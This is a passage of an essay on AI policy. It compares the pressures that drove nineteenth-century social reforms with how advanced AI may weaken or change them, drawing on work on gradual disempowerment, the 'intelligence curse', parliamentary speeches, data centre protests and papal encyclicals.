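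The dilemma is less severe for measures that would be useful whether change came quickly or slowly, such as requiring companies to report where they use AI, training inspectors and giving officials secure access to AI tools. These steps take years, but they cost relatively little and are easy to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, but they warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable AI would do serious harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

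A government could agree in advance on what would trigger more drastic measures. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose treating the intelligence explosion as under way once AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. Legislators could then settle some arguments early without imposing the rules straight away. This would work only if outsiders could check the figure, because the companies that know how much of their research AI does would also face the new rules.

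## Would the pressures that moved nineteenth-century states work on AI?

Even a law with an agreed trigger needs legislators who want to pass it. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, six kinds of pressure gave politicians a reason to act. The table gives an example of each pressure and shows how advanced AI would likely affect it. Advanced AI here means AI that could do most of the work people now do.

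| Pressure | Example | Likely effect of advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers could strike | Russia's limit on adult working hours, 1897 | Weaker |
| Rulers feared revolt | Reform Act, 1832 | Weaker |
| The state needed fit soldiers | School meals, 1906 | Weaker |
| The rich faced the same danger | London's sewers, 1858 | Stronger for some dangers, such as engineered diseases |
| Some employers gained from rules | Factory Act, 1833, on one disputed account | Much the same |
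| Reformers published evidence | Ban on women and young children in mines, 1842 | Uncertain |

Strikes, revolts and recruitment all moved nineteenth-century states to act because employers or the state needed large numbers of people, most clearly as soldiers.

### Rejected recruits and school meals

Britain fought two Boer republics in southern Africa from 1899 to 1902, and the army looked for volunteers in the industrial towns. According to the journalist Arnold White, 11,000 men in the Manchester district offered to serve between October 1899 and July 1900. Army doctors rejected 8,000 of them, and only 1,200 of the rest met the full standard for strength and chest size. In January 1902 Major-General Sir Frederick Maurice claimed that only two of every five men who tried to enlist were still effective soldiers two years later.

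The national figures were less alarming. The head of the Army Medical Service reported in 1903 that doctors had rejected 34.6% of the roughly 680,000 men they examined between 1893 and 1902. The army discharged another 3% as unfit within two years, so the total loss was under 38%, compared with the 60% that Maurice's claim implied. The volunteers were also unrepresentative of the country, because the army mainly attracted young men who were poor and out of work.

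By then many people feared that the nation was growing weaker, and in September 1903 the government appointed the Inter-Departmental Committee on Physical Deterioration. The committee heard 68 witnesses and reported in July 1904. It found no proof that each generation was less healthy than the last, but it described many underfed children living in crowded, dirty homes. It recommended medical inspections in schools and meals for hungry pupils.

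The Conservative government did little beyond letting Poor Law guardians feed some schoolchildren. In 1906 the Liberals won a large majority and 29 Labour MPs entered Parliament. One of them introduced a bill that became the Education (Provision of Meals) Act that December. The act allowed but did not require local education authorities to provide meals, and by 1911–12 only 131 of 322 authorities were doing so. A 1914 act let central government compel the others.

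This was quick by British standards. The first law came about five years after Maurice's article and the power to compel after twelve, compared with median lags of 18 and 37 years for Britain's earlier problems.

The need for soldiers alone was not enough. Socialists in Bradford and elsewhere had campaigned for school meals since the 1890s, and compulsory schooling had brought hungry children to teachers' attention. The war helped by winning over people who cared more about the empire than about poor families. The United States used the same argument in its National School Lunch Act of 1946, which describes feeding children as "a measure of national security", though the Act also helped farmers sell surplus food.

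Advanced AI would weaken this pressure if machines did most of the fighting. That has not happened yet. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use enormous numbers of drones, but in 2025 Ukraine was still badly short of infantry.

### Do states look after people because they need them?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to people's whole relationship with the state. They think people could lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to seize power. As it applies to governments, their argument makes four claims:

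- States serve their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
- AI will greatly reduce this need.
- A government that doesn't need its people has less reason to look after them.
- People will find it harder to resist, because AI will help the state to predict and suppress protest.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. A government that depends on oil revenue gains little by educating its people, and they expect the same of a government that depends on taxes from AI companies. Their title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

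British history partly supports the claim that governments help the people they need. The handloom weavers lost their economic value and never got a remedy, while schoolchildren got meals partly because the army needed recruits. But working people paid taxes on tea, sugar and beer for decades before they could vote, so being useful to the Treasury didn't give them much influence.

Parliament also helped people it did not need. In 1908 it created pensions for poor people over 70, most of whom no longer worked. The majority were women, who could not vote in parliamentary elections. Retired people are still among the best-protected groups in rich democracies. They do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers, and younger voters expect to be old themselves one day.

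The claim that AI will greatly reduce the need for people is harder to test. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of national income in the United States for over a century. In Britain, on Crafts's figures, labour's share was also nearly the same in 1840 as in 1770. Industrialization made particular trades unnecessary, but never most people's work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, which left people free to move into more complex ones, while AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. This is a forecast, and so far only 2% of American firms have reported cutting jobs because of AI.

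Oil states are the closest thing we have to evidence about how governments treat people they don't need. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, using work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

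Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by how much each ruler feared revolt. Norway avoided the resource curse in another way. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

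Political scientists also dispute how strong the resource curse is. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries back as far as 1800 and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Some governments have used such income to do more for their people, as Birmingham's council did with its gas profits. The oil states are therefore fairly good evidence that governments can neglect people they don't need, but poor evidence that democracies usually will.

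Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil states still need people to run their armies and offices, and most expect the oil to run out. These differences are good reasons to be cautious about using Norway as a guide, though no country has yet lived mainly on income from AI.

The claim about protest is the most convincing. The tsar fell in 1917 because soldiers refused to suppress the crowds, and a government with automated police and weapons might not face such a refusal. Governments are more likely to choose repression over reform when repression is likely to work, and AI could make it more likely to work in many more countries. Drago and Laine add that rulers who make concessions out of fear can later take them back, as the tsar did when he rewrote the electoral law in 1907.

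Weapons have changed the balance of power before. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine describe research on the ancient world by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors had bronze weapons, and power became concentrated. Iron weapons could arm a large part of the population, and economic inequality fell as power spread. Advanced military AI would resemble bronze if only a few governments and companies could afford it, but cheap drones might help rebels as much as rulers.

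*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of similar accounts, points out that these accounts all assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people gradually lose influence. People still have a good deal of influence and could use it to slow AI down or change how companies use it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because companies that profit from AI will spend some of the profit on influencing governments and public opinion, and no country will want to fall behind its rivals.

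### What do people have now that the weavers lacked?

When the weavers asked for a minimum wage in 1808, only about 12% of men could vote. In today's democracies almost every adult can, and a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job or pays tax. This is the best reply to the argument from dependence. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue but worry that they would matter less as politicians came to rely on AI for advice, drafting laws and even explaining what the law says. That is possible, but it would probably take longer than replacing workers.

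Governments are also much larger. Britain's civil service now has more than 500,000 staff, over ten times as many as in 1851. People who lose their jobs can claim benefits under existing laws, whereas the weavers needed Parliament to pass new ones. Rich countries spend about a fifth of national income on social programmes on average, compared with the 1–2% that England spent on poor relief.

These programmes are vulnerable because governments fund them largely by taxing work. Income taxes and social security contributions raise about half of all tax revenue in rich countries. If total wages fell by half and tax rates stayed the same, governments would lose about a quarter of their revenue just as more people needed help. According to Drago and Laine, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, so they would have to more than triple to fill the gap. Governments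 could raise that much if AI made companies far more profitable, but those companies would have a reason to resist and the money to do it.

Office workers whose jobs are threatened by AI probably also have more political influence than the weavers had. They are more numerous, they can vote, and many know how to write to a newspaper, bring a lawsuit or lobby a minister. Lawyers and doctors have professional bodies with a say in who may do their work. But the main evidence of harm from AI so far concerns workers aged 22–25, who vote less than older people and have had little time to organize.

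Workers can also apply pressure by striking, as long as employers still need them. In October 2024 American dockworkers closed ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts for three days. Their new contract, which they approved in February 2025, kept a ban on fully automated port machinery for another six years. The dockworkers had bargaining power that the weavers lacked, because a few thousand people at each port could stop a large share of the country's trade and employers could not easily replace them.

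### Shared danger, willing employers and published evidence

The other pressures depend less on people's labour. Some AI dangers, such as an engineered disease or an AI system that nobody could control, would be even harder for the rich to avoid than cholera or the Great Stink, because moving to a suburb would not help. But an engineered epidemic could kill millions of people before it led anyone to act.

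Other harms from AI would fall mainly on people with little power. Someone who loses a job or a benefit because of an automated decision poses no danger to the minister responsible. These harms are more like infant diarrhoea in the industrial towns, which caused much less alarm than cholera.

Some AI companies may support regulation because it would cost their smaller rivals more, just as owners of steam-powered mills may have supported the Factory Act of 1833 for that reason. There is no obvious reason for advanced AI to change this. Such companies would be useful allies for rules on testing and record-keeping, but much less useful for limits on the most powerful systems, because only the largest companies can build those.

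AI could help reformers by finding patterns in large collections of documents, but it also makes public opinion easier to fake. In 1848 forged signatures helped discredit the Chartist petition. In 2017, before modern chatbots, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Politicians who expect forgeries have an excuse to ignore real complaints. Reformers also have less access than the factory inspectors did, because outside researchers mostly need a company's permission to study a model it has not released.

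### What do members of parliament say about AI and work?

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied how politicians in 33 national parliaments talk about AI and work. They searched 1,514,950 speeches from January 2023 to April 2026 for terms connected with AI and automation in many languages, and found 19,411 matches. An AI model then identified 5,317 of these that dealt with work and recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what response the speaker wanted.

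The researchers compared the model's labels with those of human readers. Its labels for whether a speech concerned AI and work matched the lead reader's in 97.8% of 538 cases. On a harder set of 190 speeches, its labels matched a second reader's in 85.8%.

Politicians were paying more attention to the subject, but not much. Their figures imply that speeches about AI and work rose from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to 0.6% in early 2026. The responses they mentioned were very uneven:

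| Response | Share of mentions | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Help for firms adopting AI, public investment |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Limits on surveillance, a say for workers, taxes on robots |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining, lessons in using AI |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter working hours, basic income |

Parties differed most over whether AI was a threat. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view called AI a threat, while 80–86% of those by liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties called it an opportunity. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often. Earlier research had linked the risk of automation to support for the radical right, so Chueri and Törnberg found it striking that radical-right parties did not present AI as a danger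 to workers. Parties in government were somewhat more favourable to AI than those in opposition.

If politicians feared a revolt by displaced workers, we would expect more of them to propose compensation, as Bismarck did with insurance in the 1880s. More haven't, most likely because few people have yet lost their jobs to AI. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the people who have lost out may not have formed a large enough group to organize.

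Protection of copyright, the media and creative work accounted for 36.1% of calls for regulation, the largest share of any topic. Human oversight and the use of algorithms to manage workers had the smallest share, at 13.0%. Writers and artists are well organized and have legal rights over work that AI companies want to use, which probably helps explain the attention they get. This is slight evidence that politicians respond to groups whose contribution others still need.

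The study shows what politicians talk about, which may differ from what they do. It covers countries whose records the researchers could obtain and leaves out speeches about weapons or loss of control unless they also mention work. Chueri and Törnberg also cite surveys that found public support for slowing technological change, but the surveys covered different countries and years, so the comparison cannot show whether politicians are ignoring the public.

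### Data centres, hunger strikes and AI employees

Opposition to AI has been more effective in local politics than in national parliaments. AI companies need large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and often water, and residents can press their local council to reject them. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion of American data centre projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents objected to its use of water and power.

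The argument from dependence leaves out this kind of leverage. Companies that no longer needed workers would still need land, electricity and permits. But residents mostly object to higher bills, noise and water use, so a company could go ahead if it solved these problems, or it could build somewhere else. A national limit would be harder to avoid. Chueri and Törnberg note that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres across the United States.

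Other protesters want to stop the development of advanced AI. In September 2025 activists held hunger strikes outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, but neither company stopped its work. The following month the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until the public strongly supported superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe. Most of the prominent signatories worked outside the leading AI companies, but at least one OpenAI researcher signed.

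Employees of AI companies could apply much more pressure than outside protesters. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Few nineteenth-century strikes succeeded so quickly. But the employees used their power to restore the leader who was developing AI fastest, and many of them owned shares that would lose value if the company slowed down. Their power may also be temporary, because a threat to resign will matter much less if AI can do most of the work of building better AI.

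### Two popes on new technology

Religious leaders can also put pressure on governments, mainly through moral argument. In 1891 Pope Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter on Catholic teaching) about capital and labour. In it he described industrial workers as "isolated and helpless" before greedy employers. He rejected socialism and defended private property, but he also called for shorter hours, protection for children, unions, and wages high enough to support a frugal worker.

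In Rerum Novarum (1891), Pope Leo XIII argued that justice required governments to help workers, who were citizens by the same right as the rich. He also argued that governments depended on workers, because states grow rich only through their labour and capital cannot do without it. He wanted citizens to grow up strong enough to defend their country, eight years before the British army began turning away men in Manchester as unfit.

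Pope Leo XIV signed his encyclical on AI on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) begins with a section on "the *res novae* of our time", repeating the Latin for "new things" from the earlier title, and traces Catholic social teaching from Leo XIII to the present. In his speech at the launch, published as *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the pope compared AI with the industrial change Leo XIII saw and suggested that AI's consequences may be even greater. He called for AI to be "disarmed", meaning freed from uses that dominate, exclude or kill people.

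In the speech, Leo XIV based his argument on human dignity and did not repeat the claim that states need workers to grow rich. He said that nobody can be reduced to their productivity or mental performance. This argument would still hold if machines did all the work, but much of what Leo XIII said about dependence would not.

*Rerum Novarum* appeared 120 years after Arkwright's mill at Cromford and 58 years after Britain created its factory inspectorate. It encouraged Catholic trade unions and parties in continental Europe, but it came too late to influence most of Britain's factory laws. The Church has responded much sooner to AI, with *Magnifica Humanitas* appearing three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, but governments may not listen to it.
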